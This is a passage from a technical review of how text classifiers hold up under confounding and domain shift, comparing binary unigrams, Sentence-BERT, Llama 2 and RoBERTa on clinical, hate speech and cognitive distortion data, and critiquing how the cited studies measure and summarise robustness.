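Other combinations are impossible however many documents there are, because a positive rate can't exceed 1. With a fixed share for each source, alphas of 0.33 and 3 are both possible only if the overall positive rate is no higher than about two thirds. One setting in the Llama 2 study has a training alpha of 0.33 and an overall positive rate of 0.72, so the results at 0.72 cover a narrower range of shifts than those at 0.20.

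### Two ways to express the size of a shift

Landeiro and Culotta measure the shift as a difference between two correlations. They calculate the Pearson correlation between label and confounder in the training data and subtract the correlation in the test data. For two binary variables the correlation is

r = (p_1 − p_0) × √[ c (1 − c) / ( P (1 − P) ) ]

In the example with 1,000 documents, r is −0.44 in training and +0.44 at a test alpha of 5. The difference, training minus test, is −0.87. Landeiro and Culotta describe the sign the other way round in one passage, but their plots cover shifts in both directions.

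Ding and colleagues replaced the difference with a ratio, alpha, which they calculated separately for training and test data. The choice of measure hardly matters within one experiment. As long as P and c are fixed, a higher alpha always means a higher correlation, so both measures rank the test sets in the same order.

The choice between alpha and the correlation matters when comparing experiments, because the same alpha can correspond to different amounts of confounding. Positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1 give an alpha of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.05 and 0.01. With equal numbers of documents from each source, the correlation is −0.44 in the first case and −0.12 in the second. Alpha also depends on which class counts as positive. If the task were to find notes without drug abuse, rates of 0.5 and 0.1 would become 0.5 and 0.9, and alpha would change from 0.2 to 1.8 rather than to its reciprocal,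 5. The correlation would only change sign.

The two groups also use different scores. Landeiro and Culotta plot accuracy, which falls when a shift moves texts to the wrong side of the classification threshold. The other group uses AUPRC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts. A shift that makes all predicted probabilities too high by the same amount on the log-odds scale can therefore reduce accuracy without changing AUPRC.

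Landeiro and Culotta also average over all pairs of training and test sets with the same difference in correlation. The average for a difference of zero therefore covers both classifiers trained on strongly confounded data and classifiers trained on unconfounded data. Ding and colleagues plot a separate curve for each training alpha, so their results show how a particular training set affects robustness.

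### The robustness slope and the best and worst cases

To summarise such a curve in one number, Ding fits a straight line to the AUPRC values:

AUPRC = intercept + β × log10(test alpha)

The coefficient β is the robustness slope, the fitted change in AUPRC when the test alpha becomes ten times as large. On the logarithmic scale, alphas of 0.2 and 5 are equally far from 1 and 1.4 units apart. A slope of −0.149, which Ding uses as an illustration, therefore corresponds to a loss of 0.21 in AUPRC as alpha rises from 0.2 to 5.

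The thesis specifies base-10 logarithms, but the formula in the Llama 2 study gives no base. If Ding and colleagues used natural logarithms there, their slopes would have to be multiplied by 2.3 to compare them with those in the thesis. The choice of base does not affect comparisons between representations within either work.

A classifier that relies on the source has a negative slope if the training alpha is below 1, because raising the test alpha moves the test data away from the training data. If the training alpha is above 1, the slope is positive. Ding therefore uses the slope's absolute value to compare classifiers.

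Best-case AUPRC is the score on the curve where the test alpha equals the training alpha, and worst-case AUPRC is the score where the test alpha is the reciprocal of the training alpha. For a training alpha of 0.2, the best case is at a test alpha of 0.2 and the worst case is at 5.

"Worst" is a convention, since a test alpha of 10 would be a larger shift than 5. The reciprocal swaps the two positive rates only if both sources supply equal numbers of documents. Suppose source 0 supplies 75% of the documents and has a positive rate of 0.5 in training, while source 1 has a rate of 0.1. The overall rate is then 0.4. To keep that overall rate at a test alpha of 5, source 0 must have a rate of 0.2, and every document from source 1 must be positive.

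### The three test beds

Ding applies this method to three pairs of sources.

| Task | Source | Texts | Positive | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | University of Washington | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
| Drug abuse | MIMIC-III | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |
| Hate speech | Texts written by annotators | 41,144 | 18,969 | 46.1% |
| Hate speech | Stormfront forum | 10,703 | 1,196 | 11.2% |
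| Cognitive distortion | Text messages | 7,354 | 2,109 | 28.7% |
| Cognitive distortion | Audio diaries | 5,424 | 1,170 | 21.6% |

Both the thesis and the Llama 2 study print a positive rate of 12.2% for Stormfront, but their own counts give 11.2%.

The drug abuse texts come from the Social History Annotation Corpus, which contains only the social history sections of patients' notes. Four medical students annotated them. The corpus builders chose 71% of the original training notes with active learning, a procedure for finding especially useful examples, to include more cases of substance use, unemployment, disability and homelessness. The corpus also has labels for alcohol, tobacco, employment and housing, but Ding and colleagues chose drug abuse because its positive rate differed most between the two sources.

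For the first hate speech dataset, annotators wrote about 10,000 texts and then altered existing examples to produce new ones in three further rounds. The second consists of sentences from posts in 22 sections of Stormfront between 2002 and 2017. Ding and colleagues left out 73 sentences that the original annotators could not classify and 168 that made sense only in context. They used 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for this task.

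Cognitive distortions are unhelpful patterns of thinking, such as catastrophizing or jumping to conclusions. The text messages are from a trial in which 37 clients texted with clinicians for 12 weeks. The audio diaries are from people who hear voices. Researchers had 511 recordings transcribed and split the transcripts into sentences with a median length of ten words. Ding combines ten types of distortion into a single label, which is positive if a text contains any of them. Because one source is typed and the other spoken, the texts should contain plenty of cues to their source.

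In all three cases the simulated confounding is stronger than in the complete data. Dividing the lower positive rate by the higher gives 0.48 for drug abuse, 0.24 for hate speech and 0.75 for cognitive distortion. The thesis trains most of its classifiers at ratios of 0.2 or 5. A worst-case score is therefore a stress-test result, not a forecast of how the classifier will perform when a hospital starts using it.

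The simulation also samples individual texts rather than people, so sentences from the same diary can end up in both the training and the test set. This may make the scores higher than they would be for new patients.

### What can produce or hide a slope

A classifier with a flat line can still be useless. In the example with 1,000 documents, a classifier that ranks texts at random has an AUPRC of about 0.3 at every test alpha, so its slope is zero. Ding points out this problem and therefore reports the best-case and worst-case scores next to the slope.

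A line can be steep even when the classifier doesn't rely on the source, because positive texts may be harder to recognise in one of the sources. Suppose a classifier only checks whether a note names a drug. A drug name occurs in 90% of the positive notes from source 0, 60% of the positive notes from source 1, and 10% of the negative notes from either source. The classifier finds 255 of the 300 positives at a test alpha of 0.2, but only 195 at a test alpha of 5. It wrongly flags 70 negatives in both cases. AUPRC drops from 0.71 to 0.58, a slope of −0.09, although the classifier has learned nothing about how the sources differ in their positive rates.

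Training in both directions helps to separate reliance on the source from a difference in difficulty between the sources. If source 1 had the higher positive rate in training, a slope caused by reliance on the source would change sign, while the slope in this example would still be −0.09. The cognitive distortion data probably contain such a difference in difficulty. After Ding equalised the sources' positive rates in the training data, classifiers with Sentence-BERT embeddings still had negative slopes, about −0.12 and −0.08, whichever source originally had the higher rate. Equal rates leave no link between source and label to learn, so the remaining slope most likely comes from one source being harder to classify.

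Ding also calculates AUPRC within each source for some models. These scores can show whether one source is harder to classify than another, but they miss much of the harm from confounding, which mainly affects how texts from different sources rank against each other.

The absolute value of the slope can hide an overcorrection. In one of Ding's experiments, editing the weights of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model changed its slope on the cognitive distortion data from −0.198 to 0.152. By absolute value the model became more robust, but its AUPRC still depended on the test alpha, now rising instead of falling as the test data moved away from the training data.

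The fitted line also depends on which test alphas the researchers choose. In their first study, Ding and colleagues spaced the candidate values evenly from 0 to 10, which put 20 of them below 1 and 180 above. A line through such points would mostly reflect shifts in one direction. They acknowledged this imbalance, and the later studies use reciprocal values such as 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4. Even then, a straight line can't distinguish a steady decline from a curve that stays level and then drops sharply.

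Small differences between slopes may also be due to chance. If two classifiers' slopes differ by 0.01, one loses only 0.014 more AUPRC than the other between test alphas of 0.2 and 5. In Ding's experiments with logistic regression, the worst-case scores have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.06 across repeated runs. The thesis gives no margins of error for the slopes.

### Relaxing the constraints

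Keeping P(Z) equal in training and test data rules out mixture shift, and Ding considers it unrealistic to assume that each source's share never changes. The thesis drops this requirement and the one for P(Y), so researchers can freely choose the test set's mixture of sources and overall positive rate.

The thesis rarely changes the mixture of sources. In its tests of fine-tuned networks, each source supplies half the texts in both the training and test data, so these tests don't measure robustness to mixture shift. The overall positive rate, however, rises from 0.3 in the training data to 0.5 in the test data.

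With this change, the best case no longer has the same positive rates as training. With training rates of 0.5 and 0.1, a test alpha of 0.2 now gives test rates of 0.83 and 0.17. The positive rate has risen in both sources, and the gap between them has widened from 2.2 to 3.2 on the log-odds scale, even though Ding describes the best case as having no confounding shift. Recognising the source therefore helps more in the best case than it did in training, and does more harm in the worst case. Under the original constraints, equal alphas always mean equal positive rates, so this problem can't arise. The change also makes slopes from these tests harder to compare with those from the Llama 2 study.

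Alpha itself works only for two sources and two classes. For larger problems, Ding proposes writing out the full table of P(Y|Z) for training and test data and measuring the distance between the two tables. The example in the thesis has four hospitals and three diagnoses: no cancer, a benign tumour and a malignant one. One possible distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single hospital is

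D(train ‖ test) = Σ_y P_train(y) × log[ P_train(y) / P_test(y) ]

This distance changes if the training and test data are swapped, and it is infinite if a diagnosis that occurs in training is absent from the test data. Ding suggests the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a symmetric alternative, but the formula in the thesis is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. This average is infinite if a diagnosis is missing from one of the two datasets, and two of the four hospitals in the example have a diagnosis with a rate of zero. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of both and is always finite. Neither version indicates the direction of a shift, so a slope fitted against either could not separate shifts towards different hospitals.

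## Representations compared without adjustment

An ordinary classifier learns from texts and labels, without information about the source. Ding's thesis and two earlier studies by Ding and colleagues compare such classifiers under simulated confounding shifts. In all three works, AUPRC on the clinical notes fell more steeply with Sentence-BERT embeddings than with binary unigram vectors. On hate speech, the two representations were about equally sensitive to the shifts in one comparison, and Sentence-BERT was less sensitive in another.

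### Binary unigrams and Sentence-BERT on clinical notes

In their first study, from October 2023, Ding and colleagues trained on 2,000 clinical notes and tested on 500, with five random draws for each setting. The training alpha was 0.4, close to the ratio in the full corpus. As the test alpha rises, a larger share of the positive test notes comes from MIMIC-III, the source with the lower positive rate in training.

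The study's curves show AUPRC falling with both representations as the test alpha rose above 0.4, and falling faster with Sentence-BERT, though the study does not report slopes. With binary unigrams, the unadjusted classifiers scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across three mixtures of the two hospitals. With Sentence-BERT, scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. That range also includes adjusted classifiers, but their curves were flatter, so the 0.82 almost certainly comes from an unadjusted one.

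The highest scores in Ding and colleagues' ranges are 0.95 for binary unigrams and 0.94 for Sentence-BERT. These figures don't support what they also write, that Sentence-BERT scored best at the most favourable test alpha, in line with the general trend in language processing. The claim may hold for a single mixture of the hospitals, but in Ding's later tests on the same corpus, binary unigrams were again slightly ahead when the test alpha equalled the training alpha.

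The discussion of which representation suits which shift contains another error. It says that binary unigrams perform better at very high test alphas, but describes this as a shift towards positive notes from the University of Washington. By the study's definition of alpha, it is a shift towards MIMIC-III.

Ding and colleagues offer two reasons why the embeddings did not do better. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty may be too simple to make full use of them, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is not the strongest Sentence-BERT model. They suggested trying all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 in future work, but their next study used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 again.

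The task may also favour binary unigrams, because the name of a drug largely determines the label. An embedding has to represent the whole social history section, including the patient's job, housing and smoking, in 384 numbers.

### Five frozen representations on two tasks

The Llama 2 study, from December 2023, added a second task and a second kind of embedding. Ding and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 800 clinical notes or 4,000 hate speech texts, with a training alpha of 0.33. They fitted a robustness slope at three overall positive rates for each task. The column headings show these rates.

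| Representation | Drug abuse, 0.20 | Drug abuse, 0.48 | Drug abuse, 0.72 | Hate speech, 0.36 | Hate speech, 0.44 | Hate speech, 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigrams | −0.016 | −0.024 | −0.016 | −0.044 | −0.041 | −0.024 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 | −0.044 | −0.028 | −0.039 | −0.040 | −0.020 |
| Llama 2-7B | −0.012 | −0.024 | −0.013 | −0.038 | −0.039 | −0.023 |
| Llama 2-13B | −0.012 | −0.022 | −0.015 | −0.039 | −0.038 | −0.019 |
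| Llama 2-70B | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.022 |

On the clinical notes, the slopes for Sentence-BERT are about twice as steep as those for binary unigrams. The slope for Llama 2-7B is the same as that for binary unigrams at a positive rate of 0.48 and slightly gentler at the other two rates.

The loss in AUPRC implied by these slopes depends on the base of the logarithm, which the study doesn't specify. If the base is 10, then at a positive rate of 0.48, raising the test alpha from 0.33 to 3 lowers AUPRC by 0.04 with Sentence-BERT and by 0.02 with binary unigrams or Llama 2-7B. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.10 and 0.05. The largest gap between binary unigrams and Llama 2-7B on the clinical notes, 0.004 in the slope, amounts to less than 0.01 in AUPRC with either base.

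On hate speech, all five representations have nearly the same slope. Every embedding has a gentler slope than binary unigrams at every positive rate, but never by more than 0.006. This consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the classifiers learn from the same pool of documents and chance features of that pool affect all of them. The tables also give no margins of error.

Ding and colleagues repeated the tests with a training alpha of 3 and plotted the results. Most of the slopes became positive, as expected if the classifiers rely on the source.

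### Conflicting summaries of the same results

Ding and colleagues describe these findings inconsistently in the Llama 2 study. In the conclusion, they credit embeddings from foundation models (large pretrained models, here Sentence-BERT and Llama 2) with "some out-of-the-box robustness" because the embeddings have smaller slopes. In the results section, they find "no innate advantage" over binary unigrams. In an appendix, they rank Llama 2 as the most robust and Sentence-BERT as about as robust as binary unigrams.

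Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the embeddings with different representations. On the clinical notes, the slopes for Llama 2-7B are at most about half as steep as those for Sentence-BERT, so Llama 2 looks robust compared with the other foundation model. It has almost no advantage over binary unigrams. Llama 2-13B has a gentler slope than binary unigrams in all six columns, but only by 0.001 to 0.005.

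"No innate advantage" is therefore the better summary for Llama 2. For Sentence-BERT, it understates the problem on the clinical notes, where the embeddings were at a clear disadvantage. The appendix describes Sentence-BERT as similar to binary unigrams, which fits the hate speech results but not the clinical ones.

On hate speech, Ding and colleagues report that classifiers with Sentence-BERT and Llama 2 embeddings comfortably outperformed those with binary unigrams in AUPRC. A user would be better off with the embeddings at every test alpha, but because the slopes of the curves are nearly equal, performance would drop about as much as with unigrams if the positive rates of the sources changed.

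### The effect of model size

A larger encoder could pick up more source cues, as in Mansour and Heckel's test with two chatbots, but it could also pick up more evidence about the label. The Llama 2 slopes show no steady trend with size. Llama 2-13B has the gentlest slope of the three sizes, or ties for it, in four of the six columns. Llama 2-70B has the steepest slope in four columns and the gentlest in one. The slopes for the three sizes differ by at most 0.006 in any column.

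The comparison does not isolate size, however. Llama 2-70B was too large for the available hardware at full precision, so Ding and colleagues stored its weights in 8 bits. Its embeddings are also twice as long as those of the 7B model, which gives the logistic regression twice as many weights to fit to the same documents. These differences could hide a small benefit or harm from size.

The results also cover only one family of models. The newest encoder in any of the three works is Llama 2, released in July 2023. Current embedding models differ from it in training objective as well as size, so the lack of a trend between 7 and 70 billion parameters is a poor guide to how they would behave.

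### Three tasks and two training directions

Ding's thesis adds the cognitive distortion data and uses more extreme training alphas of 0.2 and 5, one for each direction. Its summary tables also include two fine-tuned networks, RoBERTa and Llama 2-7B, but no frozen Llama 2 embeddings. The table below gives the slopes without adjustment, with the training alpha in the column headings.

| Classifier | Drug abuse, 0.2 | Drug abuse, 5 | Hate speech, 0.2 | Hate speech, 5 | Distortion, 0.2 | Distortion, 5 | Mean absolute slope |
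|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigrams | −0.047 | 0.048 | −0.154 | 0.150 | −0.158 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.083 | 0.064 | −0.139 | 0.067 | −0.216 | 0.079 | 0.108 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | −0.044 | 0.029 | −0.232 | 0.260 | −0.226 | 0.216 | 0.168 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2-7B | −0.017 | 0.021 | −0.095 | 0.171 | −0.198 | 0.214 | 0.119 |

Binary unigrams and Sentence-BERT are about equally robust on average, with mean absolute slopes of 0.112 and 0.108, but which one is more sensitive depends on the dataset. On the clinical notes, Sentence-BERT is again more sensitive, at 0.07 compared with 0.05. On hate speech it is less sensitive, at 0.10 compared with 0.15. The difference on cognitive distortion is small, at 0.15 for Sentence-BERT and 0.14 for binary unigrams.

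Most of the gap in the hate speech result comes from one training direction. At a training alpha of 5, the slopes are 0.150 for binary unigrams and 0.067 for Sentence-BERT. At a training alpha of 0.2, they are −0.154 and −0.139, which is close, as in the Llama 2 study. That study tabulates slopes only for a training alpha of 0.33.

Sentence-BERT's slopes on cognitive distortion also differ in size, at −0.216 and 0.079. Reliance on the source should by itself give slopes of about equal size and opposite sign, while a difference in difficulty between the sources adds the same amount to both. Assuming the two effects are additive, the slopes split into a reliance of 0.15 and a constant tilt of −0.07 from the difference in difficulty. The same calculation for binary unigrams gives a reliance of 0.14 and a tilt of −0.02.

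By this estimate, classifiers rely on the source about equally with either representation. Sentence-BERT's steep slope of −0.216 comes partly from positive texts in one source being harder to recognise. The negative slopes that remained when Ding gave both sources the same positive rate are consistent with this. Averaging the absolute slopes over both training directions cancels this effect as long as the two slopes have opposite signs, so the mean measures reliance on the source better than either slope alone.

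The task affected the slopes more than the representation did. All four classifiers have their smallest mean slopes on drug abuse in the clinical notes, at 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.14 to 0.22 on cognitive distortion. The classifiers also score highest on drug abuse, which is consistent with the idea that strong evidence about the label limits the harm from source cues. A score near the maximum of 1 also leaves less room for the source to change the ranking.

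### Higher curves and flatter curves

The next table gives the best-case AUPRC followed by the worst-case AUPRC.

| Classifier | Drug abuse, 0.2 | Drug abuse, 5 | Hate speech, 0.2 | Hate speech, 5 | Distortion, 0.2 | Distortion, 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary unigrams | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.69 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.89 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.71 | 0.88 → 0.72 |
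| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.46 | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.81 → 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2-7B | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.92 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.54 | 0.91 → 0.74 |

On average, Sentence-BERT scores 0.03 higher than binary unigrams in both the best and the worst case. Each loses 0.16 from the best case to the worst, so Sentence-BERT is on average no less sensitive to the change in data sources.

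On cognitive distortion at a training alpha of 0.2, Sentence-BERT starts at 0.89 and binary unigrams start at 0.81. Both end at 0.59, so binary unigrams have no advantage at either point. Sentence-BERT has the steeper slope (−0.216, compared with −0.158) because it starts higher. A developer who looked only at slopes would choose binary unigrams.

The results are clearer on the other two tasks. On hate speech, Sentence-BERT has a higher best-case score, a higher worst-case score and a gentler slope. Its worst-case advantage is 0.09 in one training direction and 0.15 in the other, well above the standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04. On the clinical notes, binary unigrams do better on all three measures. Their worst-case advantage of 0.06 to 0.07 is also several times the standard deviation.

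These results fit the account of two opposed effects but do not prove it. On hate speech, the embedding gives a better best-case score, which suggests it carries more evidence about the label, and the classifier loses less under the shift. On the clinical notes, the embedding adds no such evidence and the classifier loses more. Cognitive distortion is an exception. Sentence-BERT scores higher there in the best case, but its mean slope is no smaller, perhaps because the embedding also distinguishes typed messages from transcribed speech more clearly. Testing this explanation would require measuring how well each representation predicts the source among texts with the same label.

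### Fine-tuned networks

Fine-tuned RoBERTa has the steepest average slope and the lowest scores in both the best and the worst case. On cognitive distortion and hate speech, its worst-case AUPRC lies between 0.37 and 0.46. If half of the test texts are positive, as in Ding's other tests of fine-tuned networks, a random ranking would do better. This can happen because the shift reverses the association between source cues and labels, so a network that relies heavily enough on those cues will tend to rank negative texts above positive ones.

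However, these figures depend heavily on the training run. The RoBERTa model in Ding's summary tables went through the training texts 20 times on these two tasks. The thesis chapter on editing network weights reports another unadjusted RoBERTa baseline, with worst-case scores of 0.58 and 0.62 on cognitive distortion and 0.58 and 0.49 on hate speech. Its worst-case score averages 0.67 over all three tasks, compared with 0.57 in the summary tables. Logistic regression with binary unigrams averages 0.66 in the same chapter, so RoBERTa is level with binary unigrams there but far behind them in the summary tables.

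Fine-tuned Llama 2-7B has the highest average scores, 0.91 in the best case and 0.74 in the worst. Its mean slope of 0.119 is slightly steeper than that for binary unigrams, so its lead also comes from higher scores overall rather than a flatter slope. The lead doesn't extend to cognitive distortion, where its worst-case scores of 0.57 and 0.54 are below those of both logistic regressions and its mean slope is about 0.21, compared with 0.14 for binary unigrams.

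In discussing the weight-editing experiments, Ding describes the unadjusted results of RoBERTa and Llama 2 as similar. They are similar on cognitive distortion at a training alpha of 0.2, but on hate speech, Llama 2's worst-case scores are 0.18 and 0.19 higher than those of the better RoBERTa baseline.

Llama 2-7B has about 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, but the comparison can't show that size caused the difference in results. Ding fine-tuned all 125 million of RoBERTa's parameters. Llama 2 was trained with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only small added matrices, in this case with about 4 million parameters. Llama 2's representation could therefore adapt much less to the 800 training texts, including their source cues. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining texts.

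SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input tokens, gives some idea of what RoBERTa had learned. Ding applied it to a model trained on the cognitive distortion data at an alpha of 5, with 10% of the diary sentences and 50% of the text messages positive. In 500 held-out diary sentences, "Okay", "Yeah", "Uh" and "Um" were among the tokens that lowered the predicted probability most, with mean SHAP values of −0.41, −0.40, −0.26 and −0.23.

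The network may have learned to associate signs of speech with diaries, and therefore with a negative label. "Okay" and "Yeah" are weak evidence for this, because a sentence that consists of little else is unlikely to express a distorted thought in either source. "Uh" and "Um" are better evidence. In the text messages, "uh" also lowered the predictions, with a mean value of −0.33, as expected if the network associated it with transcribed diaries.

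## Pretrained representations on texts from new domains

In the simulated tests, the training texts came from both sources, but when a hospital installs a finished classifier, the training data usually contain none of its notes. Researchers call a test on texts from a new source or a later period "out-of-domain", and a test on unseen texts from the training source "in-domain". Pretrained networks tend to score higher than word features in both kinds of test. Whether their scores also drop less on a new source varies by task.

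### Film reviews, captions and restaurants

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one source or genre, then tested it on that one and a related one. For sentiment, they paired SST-2, which has short film reviews by experts, with IMDb, which has full-length reviews by the public. For sentence similarity, they used pairs of captions and pairs of news sentences.

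The simplest model was a bag of words, which represents a text by the words in it. Other models averaged word vectors (word2vec or GloVe), processed them in order with a recurrent network (LSTM), or applied a convolutional network (ConvNet) to short runs of them. The pretrained transformers included BERT and RoBERTa Large, both fine-tuned on the task.

The table gives the in-domain score followed by the out-of-domain score. The sentiment scores are accuracies in percent, and the similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

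| Model | Sentiment, SST-2 → IMDb | Sentiment, IMDb → SST-2 | Similarity, image → video captions | Similarity, headlines → other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 → 73.9 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 39.7 → 4.4 | 26.8 → 10.1 |
| Averaged GloVe | 80.3 → 74.5 | 83.5 → 77.5 | 61.2 → 6.1 | 53.4 → 25.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 79.8 → 43.1 | 69.9 → 25.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 67.4 → 9.8 |
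| BERT Base | 91.9 → 87.5 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 87.0 → 69.9 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 → 92.8 | 94.3 → 91.0 | 94.2 → 94.3 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

On the similarity task, the word-based models lose most of their performance, but BERT and RoBERTa do not. A bag-of-words model trained on the video captions reaches 60.7, so the captions are not especially hard. The gap between old and new models is much smaller on sentiment, where the bag-of-words model loses about 7 points in each direction and BERT Base loses about 4.

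These losses may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two test sets as well as the change of domain. An alternative is to hold the test set fixed and change the training data. On IMDb, training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowers accuracy by 12.0 points for the bag of words and 4.3 for BERT Base. On SST-2, training on IMDb instead lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points for the bag of words and again by 4.3 for BERT Base. By this measure, the bag of words is more robust than BERT Base when tested on SST-2, although BERT Base is still more accurate in both cases.

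Hendrycks and colleagues also split Yelp reviews by cuisine into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. Averaged over the 12 ways to train on one cuisine and test on another, the bag of words loses 2.5 points and averaged GloVe vectors lose 3.9, while BERT Base, RoBERTa and a ConvNet with word2vec lose only 0.8 to 1.0. A dense representation alone evidently doesn't make a classifier robust, and on this mild shift the ConvNet does about as well as RoBERTa.

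Larger versions of BERT did not lose less performance on new domains than smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues think its larger and more diverse pretraining data may be the reason. They point out that the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

### Effective robustness

A classifier that is more accurate in-domain will usually be more accurate on a new source as well, so a higher out-of-domain score is weak evidence of robustness. Effective robustness corrects for this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applies the idea to image classifiers:

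effective robustness = out-of-domain accuracy − out-of-domain accuracy predicted from in-domain accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose three word-feature classifiers score 80%, 84% and 88% in-domain, and 70%, 73% and 76% on a new source. The line through them rises by 0.75 points per point of in-domain accuracy, so it predicts 79% on the new source for a classifier that scores 92% in-domain. A pretrained model that scores 92% and 79% has an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats all three classifiers on the new source. One that scores 92% and 84% has an effective robustness of 5 points. The raw drop in accuracy would be misleading here, because the pretrained model on the line loses 13 points and the weakest word-feature classifier loses only 10.

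More training data does not guarantee positive effective robustness. In the image study, a network trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 percentage points.

The same calculation is possible for the film reviews, where seven models use a bag of words or word vectors. When these models train on SST-2, a line fitted to their accuracies predicts that BERT Base will reach 85.2% on IMDb. It reaches 87.5%, which is 2.3 points above the line and hardly better than one of the ConvNets, which is 2.1 points above it. RoBERTa is 4.3 points above the line. The predictions for BERT Base and RoBERTa are rough because they extend the line beyond the accuracies of the models it was fitted to.

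The models trained on IMDb can be compared directly because their in-domain accuracies are almost the same. The two ConvNets and the LSTM with GloVe vectors score 91.0% to 91.3%, and BERT Base scores 91.8%. On SST-2, the first three score between 79.9% and 83.0%, while BERT Base scores 87.6%. Higher overall accuracy can't explain that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that explanation in general, and the results for the similarity task clearly support them. For sentiment, the support comes mainly from the models trained on IMDb.

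### Harder test sets and prompted language models

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, consider such pairs of datasets too similar for a serious test of robustness. When they compared the average sentence embedding of each sentiment dataset, SST and IMDb had a similarity of 85 out of 100, among the highest of any pair. They also fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained transformer, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb's film reviews.

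Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks. For each task, they chose one large, varied training set and three test sets that come from different kinds of source, bear little resemblance to the training set, and cause a large drop in performance. The Amazon-trained model scored 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to mislead classifiers. Because Yuan and colleagues preferred datasets on which this model failed, these scores reflect difficult cases and are weak evidence of how it would perform on an average new source. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had assembled 13 out-of-domain test sets for eight tasks in *GLUE-X*, but Yuan and colleagues object that these were chosen largely for their popularity.

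BOSS also complicates the use of effective robustness, because a straight line fitted to weak models would poorly predict the out-of-domain performance of strong ones on some tasks. On sentiment, in-domain and out-of-domain scores rose together along a straight line. On question answering, the line bent, and most of the out-of-domain gain came after in-domain scores were already high. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, out-of-domain accuracy mostly fell at first as in-domain accuracy improved, then recovered.

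Large language models that received only instructions did worse than the fine-tuned model in-domain and better elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews, 77.0% on SST, 68.3% on the tweets and 74.5% on DynaSent. Its pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and selecting datasets on which T5-large performed poorly also favours other models. However, using a model this way has an advantage for pooled data, because the model never trains on the pooled labels and so can't learn from them that one hospital has more positive notes than another.

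### Word-feature baselines in 2026

BOSS doesn't include a word-feature classifier for comparison, but two evaluations from September 2026 do. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested classifiers that assign product codes to government purchases in the American states of California and Washington. The California records have a median length of 19 characters and 13,399 possible codes. The Washington records are full Amazon product titles with 2,629 codes. Gupta tested the classifiers on a random sample, on later periods and on suppliers absent from training. Naive Bayes and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the code of the most similar training text, used TF-IDF. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was fine-tuned on the purchases. The scores are accuracies in percent.

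| Classifier | California, random | California, later | California, new suppliers | Washington, random | Washington, later | Washington, new suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 41.0 | 33.7 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

DistilBERT and naive Bayes lose similar amounts. With new suppliers, DistilBERT loses 11.2 points in California and 1.3 in Washington, compared with 12.2 and 1.1 for naive Bayes. The nearest-neighbour method also uses TF-IDF but loses more in every test, so the loss depends on the classifier as well as the representation.

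Repeated purchases explain part of these losses. About 60% of the texts in the random samples also occur in the full training data, compared with 42% to 46% of the texts in the other tests. Gupta scored unseen texts separately. Replacing TF-IDF with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in the nearest-neighbour method raised accuracy on these texts from 29.2% to 34.8% in California and from 73.9% to 76.6% in Washington. On repeated texts, it raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. This fits the idea that embeddings help mainly when the wording changes.

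Gupta ran each test only once. Gupta also owns a company that sells purchase classification, although the data for these tests are public. The results for DistilBERT, a compressed model, may understate what transformers can do, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that compression can reduce robustness.

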